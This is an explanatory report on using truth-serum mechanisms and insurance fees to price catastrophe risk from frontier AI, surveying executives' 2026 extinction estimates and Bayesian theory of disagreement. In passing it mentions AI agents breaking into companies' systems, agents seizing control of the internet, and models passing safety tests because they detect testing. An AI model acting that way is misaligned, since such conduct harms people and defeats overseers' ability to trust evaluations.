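# Honest disagreement among AI developers about catastrophe risk, and how to elicit and price their estimates

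## What a truth serum is and why it has been proposed for AI developers

In economics, a truth serum is a rule for paying people for their opinions so that each person expects to earn most by answering honestly, even though nobody can check whether the answers are correct. The best-known example is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004. Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that a government use Prelec's method on the companies that build the most advanced AI. The companies, together with outside experts, would report how likely they think a disaster is, and the government would charge the companies for the risk.

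One reason to charge AI developers for risk in advance is that some losses would be too large for anyone to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make developers careful. But developers know more about their systems than the state does, and charging them more for higher risk gives them a motive to understate it.

### Losses too large for anyone to pay

Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. A firm that owns $5 billion and could cause $100 billion of harm can lose at most $5 billion, so it ignores the other $95 billion and spends too little on safety.

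Insurance fills only part of the gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimated that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and found that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, given their finances in mid-2025. Trout thought Anthropic might be an exception, and left OpenAI's case open because it depended on whether investors would put in more money or pull out.

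The startups' finances have changed since then, but growth only raises the amount of damages they could pay. A large enough catastrophe would still bankrupt any company, and after human extinction there would be no claimant and no court. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against extinction.

One remedy, suggested by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is for courts to award punitive damages for smaller harms that tend to go along with uninsurable ones. Trout doubts that this would work, because it would need a major change in legal doctrine, suitable smaller harms may be hard to find, and courts would be guessing at how closely the smaller harms correlate with the uninsurable ones. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

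Trout prefers that governments act as insurers of last resort, as they have before. The United States backs private terrorism insurance and promises to cover certain losses for the operators of nuclear power plants. Trout argues for doing this openly because governments already bear the risk, since none can credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster. Charging a fee beforehand at least recovers some of the cost.

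A fee makes people more careful only if it depends on the risk. The nuclear fee didn't, because the regulator calculated it by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it only by designing a smaller plant. To tie a fee to the risk, the official needs an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. This is the engineer's prior, the belief someone holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. An internal safety test then gives a worrying result, which occurs with 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. This result is a signal, the private evidence a respondent has. Because the result is four times as likely if the model is dangerous, the odds rise fourfold, from 2:98 to 8:98, and the engineer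 now puts the chance at about 7.5%. This is the posterior, the belief after taking the signal into account.

Respondents have a common prior if they all start from the same belief and differ only in the signals they have seen. Suppose a colleague also started at 2%, ran a separate test of the same kind, got a reassuring result and is now at about 0.5%. The two disagree, but if they share their results they both return to 2%.

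With heterogeneous priors, respondents start from different beliefs. A colleague who started at 20% and saw the same worrying result as the engineer would now be at 50%. The two would still disagree, even though they have the same evidence and both did the arithmetic correctly.

The standard way to get an honest probability from a forecaster is to pay them using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. One version pays $100 minus $100 times the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of a major cloud outage this year expects to earn $91 by reporting 10% and $90.36 by reporting 2%. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects to earn 100 − 100[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²]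 dollars, which is highest when *p* equals *q*.

This payment rule fails if the forecast is about human extinction instead of the outage. Nobody can collect after extinction, so the only payment that matters is the one made if it doesn't happen, which is 100 − 100*p*² dollars and is highest at *p* = 0. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets $99 for reporting that and $100 for reporting zero. Ordinary bets fail for the same reason. A contract that pays out on extinction is worthless to its holder whatever the holder believes, so its price gives no information about beliefs. People would be alive to collect after a smaller catastrophe, but the other side of the bet might be bankrupt by then, and the official would have needed the estimate years earlier.

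Peer prediction lets the official pay respondents without waiting for the outcome. Each respondent is paid by how well their report predicts another respondent's report. For example, two inspectors might visit the same plant separately. If one reports a crack, the official uses that report to calculate the probability that the other will report one too, then scores this forecast against the other's report. To calculate the probability, the official needs to know the inspectors' common prior.

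Prelec's method removes that last requirement by asking respondents for the forecast. Each respondent chooses an answer from a fixed list and estimates how the others will answer. Respondents earn more if their answer is more common than the group forecast on average, and they also earn something for accurate forecasts. Suppose an agency asks whether the chance of some disaster is above 1%. Respondents forecast on average that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes gain, while those who said no lose because 60% gave that answer, against a forecast of 75%.

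The truth serum rewards honesty because people treat their own evidence as a sign of what others have seen. Someone who has seen a worrying test result thinks others are more likely to have seen one too, so they expect "yes" to be more common than people without such a result expect. They therefore expect the share of "yes" answers to exceed the average forecast. The same reasoning applies to everyone's honest answer, so there is a truth-telling equilibrium, in which each respondent does best by being honest if the others are honest. In Prelec's version, the proof assumes a common prior.

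### Trout's programme

Trout calls the scheme the AI Disaster Insurance Program. It would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of "effective compute", which is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each training run in return for indemnity.

The fee would depend on estimates of how bad each kind of disaster would be and how likely it is. Trout would rely on a government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, to estimate the severity. A survey, held perhaps once a year, would estimate the likelihood by asking how probable each disaster is within a given period for an AI trained on a given amount of compute. The scale of fees would then stay the same until the next survey. A developer that had not taken part in the latest survey could not train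 a new frontier model in the meantime, and regular participants might get a small discount.

Developers would be a minority of the respondents. Trout wants the vast majority to be independent experts with no conflict of interest, and would also admit insurers and government agencies that have none. The honest equilibrium depends on this, because respondents have reason to be honest only when they expect most of the others to be, and everyone can see that developers gain from low estimates.

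The temptation for a developer could still be large. As an illustration, suppose the agency put the loss at $1 trillion, averaged the estimates of 100 respondents and charged each developer the average probability times the loss. A developer that believed 1% and reported zero would save $100 million on a single fee. Trout offers two ways to deal with this:

- The agency could raise the truth serum's payments so far that they outweigh the saving.
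- It could leave a developer's own estimate out when it calculates that developer's fee.

If each developer's fee is calculated without its own estimate, developers could still agree to report low numbers. But each would be tempted to break the agreement, because a higher report raises only its competitors' fees. An exaggerated report would also raise competitors' fees, which Trout does not discuss.

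Trout would back the survey with heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. Participants could not poll the experts themselves shortly before the official survey. The agency would spend the fees on public purposes, including safety research. Developers would choose which research projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more contributors. The programme would either expire on a set date or gradually shift responsibility back to the companies.

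Trout claims that the truth serum could "reliably extract and aggregate honest risk estimates" from experts, including the insured developers, and that it should cost less than government inspections and draw on a wider range of private information. Developers could reveal what their secrets imply about the risk without revealing the secrets, which Trout expects to make their relations with government more cooperative.

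The evidence behind these claims is mostly theoretical. Trout says that the available studies agree with the theory but that more tests are needed. He cites one study of the truth serum, published in the Journal of Marketing Research in 2013. Trout also recommends basing the fee on effective compute. On its own, this would repeat the fault of the nuclear fee, because a developer could pay less only by training smaller models. Safety work would lower the fee only through the next survey, once respondents had revised their estimates. Unless the agency asked about each developer separately, most of the benefit would go to the whole industry.

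Even the latest version of Trout's paper does not discuss what happens if respondents start from different priors. Its explanation of the ban on private polls comes closest. Trout writes that the truth serum works only if respondents forecast the other answers from their private information on the topic, and that a recent poll would replace that information. Forecasting this way depends on a common prior. A respondent who thinks the others start from quite different beliefs may see a worrying test result and still expect almost everyone to say no.

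### Where policy stands

No government runs a programme like this, and the US Treasury has taken a position that leaves little room for one. On 15 September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not exempt AI companies from liability. He argued that the surest safeguard is to hold the companies responsible for their products, and warned against giving them "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A few days later he told CNBC that the companies could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and also ask to be relieved of liability, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*.

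*Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) describes two requests the companies had made. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety standards with each other. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

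Trout's programme differs from both because the developer pays for its protection. Bessent's objection still applies in part, since the Treasury Secretary also said on CNBC that the government would not take over responsibility from the companies, and an indemnity does roughly that. If the fee matches the expected loss, the developer has already paid for the harm it may cause. But if developers have talked down the estimate of that loss, the public is giving them the liability shield that Bessent refused.

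Congress has been moving towards more liability for AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, and a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. But existing law may not reach very far. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, October 2026) found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage.

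*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said that on 12 November 2026 the White House AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that developers would report critical incidents. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened developers with consequences for late reporting. The change concerns action by regulators and does not indemnify anyone against a catastrophe, but the reasoning is close to Trout's argument that a company will disclose less if it expects to be punished for what it discloses.

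Trout has moved towards private insurance. In the 2025 article, Trout still mentions government cover for uninsurable disasters, but says that for existential risks the fee would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes a company bear the cost it imposes on others. In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani argued in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* for a mutual insurer that would put the AI companies' own money at stake.

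Another proposal, published in Lawfare, would make AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what a single firm can pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, suggests that the federal government have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

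Pricing the risk under these schemes still requires a probability, and the developers will still know things that outsiders do not. Some will report a low number and some a high one. The official needs to know whether sincere differences of this kind break the truth serum, so that honesty is no longer a developer's best strategy. The official also needs to know whether anyone can tell an honest optimist, who reports a low risk and believes it, from a strategic underreporter, who seeks to gain by reporting a lower risk than they believe. Trout counts overconfidence among the biases of a young industry full of venture-backed startups, so a low number from one of its founders may well be sincere.

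## How far AI leaders' estimates of catastrophe differ

AI executives often talk about catastrophe in public, so an official who needs their estimates could start with those statements. Some have given figures, which range from 0% to 25%. But they were answering different questions, and several of them doubt that the others mean what they say.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

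Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the post in full.

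On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that, without more work on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed with his assessment (CNA, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

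The firmest denial came from Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry depends on. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of a new company called AMI Labs, said in an interview that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026). The article is titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but LeCun used the words "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. He blamed those incidents on poor design and poor human oversight.

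### What each of them has said

Insiders call their estimate of the chance of disaster p(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several of these estimates, including earlier ones from Amodei and Musk. The table lists these with the statements from the dispute. A frontier developer here means a company that trains the most capable models.

| Person | Heads a frontier developer? | Figure given | Event or view | Horizon | Date | Source |
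|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | Before September 2026 | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, Anthropic | None | AI agents able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | 12 September 2026 | Veiga |
| Elon Musk | Yes, xAI | About 20% | p(doom), not defined | Not stated | Before September 2026 | Scribner |
| Sam Altman | Yes, OpenAI | None | Models are developing faster than people can anticipate | Not stated | September 2026 | Scribner |
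| Mark Zuckerberg | Yes, Meta | None | Opposes a coordinated slowdown | Not stated | September 2026 | ABC News |
| Evan Hubinger | No, leads alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | Maxwell |
| Jensen Huang | No, heads Nvidia, a supplier | 0% | The end of the world | 2030 | September 2026 | Hong |
| Yann LeCun | No, heads AMI Labs | None | Not worried about AI wiping out humanity | Not stated | 1 October 2026 | Forlini |

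The table omits Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. The closest thing to his position is a statement by Google as a company. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could not say how big the risk is. Former insiders testified at the same hearing that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

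Anthropic had no figure for the council, although its chief executive and its head of alignment science, Hubinger, had each published one. Hubinger had specified that his was personal. Anyone who surveys developers will have to decide whose estimate counts as the company's, because people at the same company have different beliefs.

The two people in the table who dismiss the risk most firmly do not head frontier developers. In Trout's scheme, Nvidia would pay no fee for selling chips, and AMI Labs would pay one only if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The two heads of frontier developers who gave figures, Amodei and Musk, gave similar ones. Public statements do not show how much the companies that would pay the fee disagree, because Altman and Zuckerberg gave policy positions rather than estimates. Zuckerberg may oppose a coordinated slowdown because he thinks the risk is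 small, or because he thinks companies can manage a large risk on their own.

### Why the figures cannot be compared as they stand

As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Extinction is the narrowest definition, so a consistent forecaster must give it a probability no higher than that of the broader ones. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is for a catastrophic outcome. If he thought one in five such catastrophes would kill everyone, his figure for extinction would be 2% to 5%, less than half of Hubinger's. If he thought all of them would, his figure could be higher than Hubinger's.

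The word "catastrophic" can cover many kinds of harm. Scribner includes a chart from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland showing experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The lowest estimate on the chart, for harm from false information, is 12.8%. That is higher than Hubinger's 10% and covers a shorter period, but the experts are very unlikely to have meant that false information would kill everyone.

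The estimates also cover different periods. Huang was speaking about 2030 and Hubinger about the next ten years. Hubinger's 10% would come to about 4% by the end of 2030 if it were spread evenly over the decade, and less if he expects most of the danger to come later, from more capable systems. Scribner gives no time horizon for Amodei's or Musk's figures, which makes them hard to use. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years is about 4.4% a year, while a 20% chance within a century is about 0.2% a year. An annual fee based on the first would be about twenty times as high as one based on the second.

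Some of the estimates also depend on what people do next. Amodei said that an extra year or two spent on alignment "could greatly reduce the risk", as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Suppose two executives both think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if companies race and 5% if they slow down. One thinks a slowdown is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely. The first will report 8% and the second 17%, although they agree about the technology and differ only about politics. Huang told CBS that companies should go as fast as they can "but not faster than we should", so he may be assuming that they will be careful when he estimates the risk at 0%.

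There is less disagreement about today's models. Hubinger considers their risk low. In August, Anthropic also rated as low the risk that highly capable AI would carry out research on its own with catastrophic results, though it was less confident than before. According to a Korean report, LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

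The dispute is about future systems. LeCun said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. Hubinger fears systems that improve themselves until they threaten everyone. If an official asked both about a model released last month, their answers might be similar. Trout's survey would include a question about a model trained on a given amount of compute, and their answers would probably differ more as that amount rose.

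Hubinger and Huang were talking about AI in general, but a developer would pay a fee for its own training run. It could believe that the industry has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that its own next model accounts for a small fraction of that risk. Coxon said that Anthropic understands the stakes and keeps racing because it fears that others would be less responsible. A company that reasons this way would probably think that most of the danger comes from its competitors.

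The numbers are also rough. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, recently gave a range of 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun agrees that such estimates are wild guesses. Amodei wrote in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

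### What remains of the gap

Huang's and Hubinger's figures are the easiest to compare because both concern something like the end of humanity. Over the same period, Huang's estimate is 0% and Hubinger's is perhaps 4%, or less if Hubinger expects the danger to come late. Amodei's range also shrinks when adjusted. If one catastrophe in five meant extinction and half of the danger fell after 2030, his estimate of extinction by 2030 would be between 1% and 2.5%.

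These gaps look small in percentage points, but they imply large differences in a fee proportional to the probability. A developer that reports 2% would pay twenty times as much as one that reports 0.1%. Huang's zero would mean no fee, and if he means it literally, no evidence could change it, because multiplying odds of zero by any number still gives zero. But people also say "0%" when they mean that something is too unlikely to worry about, so an official would have to ask whether Huang means one in a thousand or one in a billion. The first implies a fee a million times as high as the second.

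LeCun gave no figure for p(doom), but he has written that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Readers can infer an upper limit on his estimate only if they know how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is.

There is better evidence that real differences remain when everyone answers the same question. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Over half put it at 10% or more, and a large minority put it lower. The respondents were mostly academics, so the survey is weak evidence about executives, but loose wording cannot explain the whole spread.

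### Accusations of bad faith

Huang does not believe that the executives who warn of disaster mean it. He told CBS that their claims made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He said he did not know their motives, but suggested that the companies want relief from laws that already apply to them, which is close to the argument Scott Bessent made to Congress that month. Huang had already called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" in July (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

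Huang finds the claim unbelievable, so he concludes that the people making it do not believe it either. An official who reasoned this way would treat every estimate far from their own as dishonest.

LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose followers worry a great deal about risks from AI. He also called Amodei "deluded". A deluded person believes what they say, so LeCun was accusing him of an error rather than a lie. The distinction matters because a truth serum can discourage lies but not errors.

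Amodei made his own accusation in an interview with CBS News on 13 September, saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He probably meant that companies had played the risks down, since he also said that the industry needed to slow down. A month earlier, he had contrasted honesty with an approach that "ignores or distracts from" risks that people understand are real (Ma, 2026). He was talking about the industry as a whole, so the quotation does not show that any particular low estimate is a lie. Amodei was more generous in January, when he wrote that there was some chance that the sceptics were right.

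Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. Unlike Huang, he is reporting something he says he heard, but he gives no names or private figures to compare with the public ones.

### Reasons to give a high or a low figure

Alexander lists three motives that critics attribute to companies that warn about extinction:

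- Warnings advertise the product, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to be useful at work.
- Warnings draw attention away from harms that are happening now, such as plagiarism.
- Warnings encourage regulation that leaves the market to a few large companies with good political connections.

The last is the most popular. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) similarly accused Amodei of wanting the kind of regulation that Anthropic can afford. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei had already denied in July 2025 that he was trying to control the industry, and was angry at being called a "doomer".

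Alexander thinks all of these stories are false. He argues that researchers with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also thinks the supposed plots would be very stupid. LeCun disagrees with Alexander about the risk but supports him on this point, calling the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

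This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but weaker evidence for any particular figure. Someone who has feared AI for twenty years might still quote the top of their range when trying to win support for a slowdown. Amodei has also said that honesty about risk may be better for public trust than ignoring it, so a frank warning may bring some commercial benefit even if he fully believes it.

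Other interests favour a low estimate. Nvidia sells more chips if companies build AI at full speed, although Hong points out that spending on protection against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. LeCun, who argues that robots will need a completely new kind of AI, runs a young company that would suffer if governments slowed the whole field.

The division also partly follows business models. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, found that Western frontier developers favoured a slowdown, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much less keen. Restrictions on releasing powerful models would hurt open-weight supporters more. This does not show that either group is lying, since people may also choose a business that fits what they already believe.

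Hubinger's post is harder to explain as self-interest, because he admitted that his employer was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Even so, the post supported the slowdown that his chief executive called for a few days later.

None of these public estimates determined what the speaker's company had to pay. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a developer had to pay its expected cost, a 10% estimate would mean a premium of $100 billion and a 25% estimate a premium of $250 billion. Amodei could give that range in an interview at no cost to Anthropic, but he would have a strong reason to give a lower one if it set the company's premium.

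## Sorting disagreement into evidence, starting beliefs and motives

A developer might report a low probability of catastrophe because its tests came out well, because its leaders were sceptical to begin with, or because reporting a low figure costs it less. An official can't tell which from the number alone, but can start to separate these causes by asking every developer the same precise question, letting them see each other's evidence, and then asking again.

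### The procedure

1. Fix one event, one period and the conditions that people should assume.
2. Ask each respondent privately for a probability and the reasons for it. Also ask how far particular test results would change it.
3. Let the respondents exchange evidence, in confidence where necessary.
4. Ask the same question again.
5. Compare the two sets of answers.

Estimates can depend heavily on how the event is defined. Scribner reprinted a chart of expert estimates from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study's 272 experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. They put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% without added safeguards, and at 12% if governments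 and companies take cost-effective precautions. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same date, but with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

Saeri and colleagues warn that some experts may have thought mainly about money and others about deaths, and that they may have imagined different precautions. The official should therefore choose one kind of loss and write down the precautions.

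Risk estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is, by 2100, to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A question about catastrophe risk should therefore say which speed to assume.

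Even the verb in a question can change the estimate people give. In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one face and might have one on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, but four in six is reasonable if they ask whether a star could come up.

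The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a related mistake, discussed in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. It had presented a forecast of what other panellists would think as if it were the probability of the event. An official who uses Prelec's truth serum collects both numbers and has to keep them apart.

To help experts exchange evidence, the official could use the Delphi method, as Saeri and colleagues did. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they read each other's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to famous colleagues. Reading the reasons helps clear up disagreements that came from misunderstanding a definition. Trout is one of the study's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts.

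A developer will not want competitors to see its safety tests, but it could show them to reviewers appointed by the official. The reviewers would tell the other respondents what each test measured and how often the model failed. The reviewers would need a list of every test the developer ran, because otherwise the developer could share only the tests with reassuring results.

### Reading the gap that remains

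Suppose an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a pessimist puts it at 20%. The reviewers then report a test result that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The optimist's odds go from 1:999 to 5:999, or about 0.5%. The pessimist's odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%.

The optimist and the pessimist treated the evidence the same way, but the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 55. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the fee matched the expected loss, the fee based on the optimist's estimate would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion, and the fee based on the pessimist's would rise from $200 billion to $556 billion.

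The official should therefore compare odds. The pessimist's odds were about 250 times the optimist's both before and after the test. Different priors produce this pattern, because evidence that people interpret the same way multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

Moving the optimist to 50% would take evidence about 1,000 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Four independent results as strong as the first would bring the optimist to 38%, and a fifth would bring them to 76%. By then the pessimist would be at 99.9%. Tests of the same model are rarely independent, so moving the optimist past 50% could take many more than five results.

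| What the official sees after the exchange | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates meet | People had seen different evidence or understood the question differently | People gave in to the group |
| Everyone's odds change by the same factor and the gap remains | Different priors | A developer is pretending to have a low prior |
| The odds change by different factors, or in opposite directions | People read the evidence differently | Someone has evidence they did not share |
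| Someone moves less than they had said they would | Wishful thinking, or an interest in a low figure | They found a real fault in the test |

### Why honest people might be expected to agree

Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior for an event and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they never show each other their evidence.

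The two engineers in the first section of this reference both started at 2% and ran separate tests of the same kind. The first got a worrying result and went to 7.5%, while the second got a reassuring one and went to 0.5%. Suppose they tell each other only these percentages. The second engineer knows that 7.5% can only come from a worrying result and moves up to 2%. The first infers from 0.5% that the other test was reassuring and moves down to 2%. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, as quoted by Econlib.

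Now suppose that one engineer started at 20% and went to 50% after a worrying result, while the other started at 2% and went to 0.5% after a reassuring one. Both know each other's starting estimate, so each can still work out the other's result. The two results cancel out, so the engineers return to 20% and 2%. They still disagree, even though they have nothing more to learn from each other.

The result does not require exact common knowledge, a demanding condition that executives who have argued in public may not meet. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that large disagreements remain impossible under a weaker version of the condition. If AI leaders had a common prior and believed each other's figures, their estimates should be much closer together.

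Developers may not believe each other's figures. Huang knows what the executives who warn of disaster have said, but he thinks they have ulterior motives, so he has no reason to treat their estimates as evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises this as a general difficulty for applying Aumann's theorem, since people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge. The paper also calls the theorem's assumption of identical priors "problematic".

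### Whether honest people can have different priors

The economist Stephen Morris defended models with differing priors in a 1995 article, *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*. Rationality, as usually defined, requires consistent beliefs that respond correctly to evidence, but not any particular starting beliefs. In 1998 the economist Faruk Gul questioned whether a common prior makes sense for people who never had the same information at an earlier stage, which is true of Huang and Hubinger.

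Hanson disagrees. His Overcoming Bias post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* offers one of the few arguments for why rational people should have the same prior. He argues that some origins of a prior are less reasonable than others. For example, if someone had put a probe in your brain a few minutes ago and changed your prior at random, you would probably want to undo the change.

Hanson then imagines a person who does not yet know which prior they or anyone else will receive. The prior they end up with should match what this earlier self would believe on learning who got which one. He shows that a person who meets this condition can have an unusual prior only if they believe that the process that produced it tracked the truth and that the processes that produced other people's priors did not.

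An earlier post on Overcoming Bias describes two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that nature might just as easily have swapped their priors. So neither can attribute the difference in priors to genes, because the genes a person inherits have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

By this argument, an AI optimist would have to think that they would have been a pessimist if AI were dangerous, and that the actual pessimists would have been pessimists either way. LeCun could point to his decades of work on neural networks, but Hinton has similar experience and puts the risk at 10% to 20%. Experience is also a kind of evidence, and people can at least partly explain what they learned from it.

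Hanson also points out that people with a common prior could not expect to go on disagreeing. If you tell someone you expect their estimate to be too high, they should take this into account, and you should expect them to. Yet people often expect a disagreement to continue. LeCun, for example, presumably did not expect to change Amodei's mind by calling him "deluded".

Cowen and Hanson doubt that most disagreements are honest. They suspect that people assume they reason better than others, but object when others assume the same. If Hanson is right, many honest optimists are unreasonable, but they are not lying to the official.

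*Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) sets some requirements on how each person reasons and replaces the common prior with the assumption that people with the same information assign the same probabilities. An official could partly check this assumption by giving an optimist and a pessimist the same file. If they still disagree after reading all of it, either the assumption is false or one of them knows something that is not in the file.

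### Why more evidence may not settle the matter

Economists often defend the common prior by arguing that people who see enough of the same evidence will end up agreeing. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a 1962 result of this kind by Blackwell and Dubins. When two people see the same unlimited stream of evidence, their predictions about future events will converge, as long as their priors are not dogmatic. If Huang means his 0% literally, and others think the risk is above zero, the result does not apply to their disagreement.

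People can agree on what will be observed and still disagree about what it means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied people who are slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth. In their example, inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they then found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments.

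Safety tests are open to the same doubt, because a model may pass either because it is safe or because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs many thousands of tests and the model passes 99%. The optimist and the pessimist agree that this pass rate is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. The pessimist's estimate of catastrophe falls from 20% to 7.7%, and the optimist's from 0.1% to 0.03%. More tests of the same kind will not bring them closer, because both already expect the model to pass 99% of them. The pessimist's odds of catastrophe would still be about 250 times as high as the optimist's.

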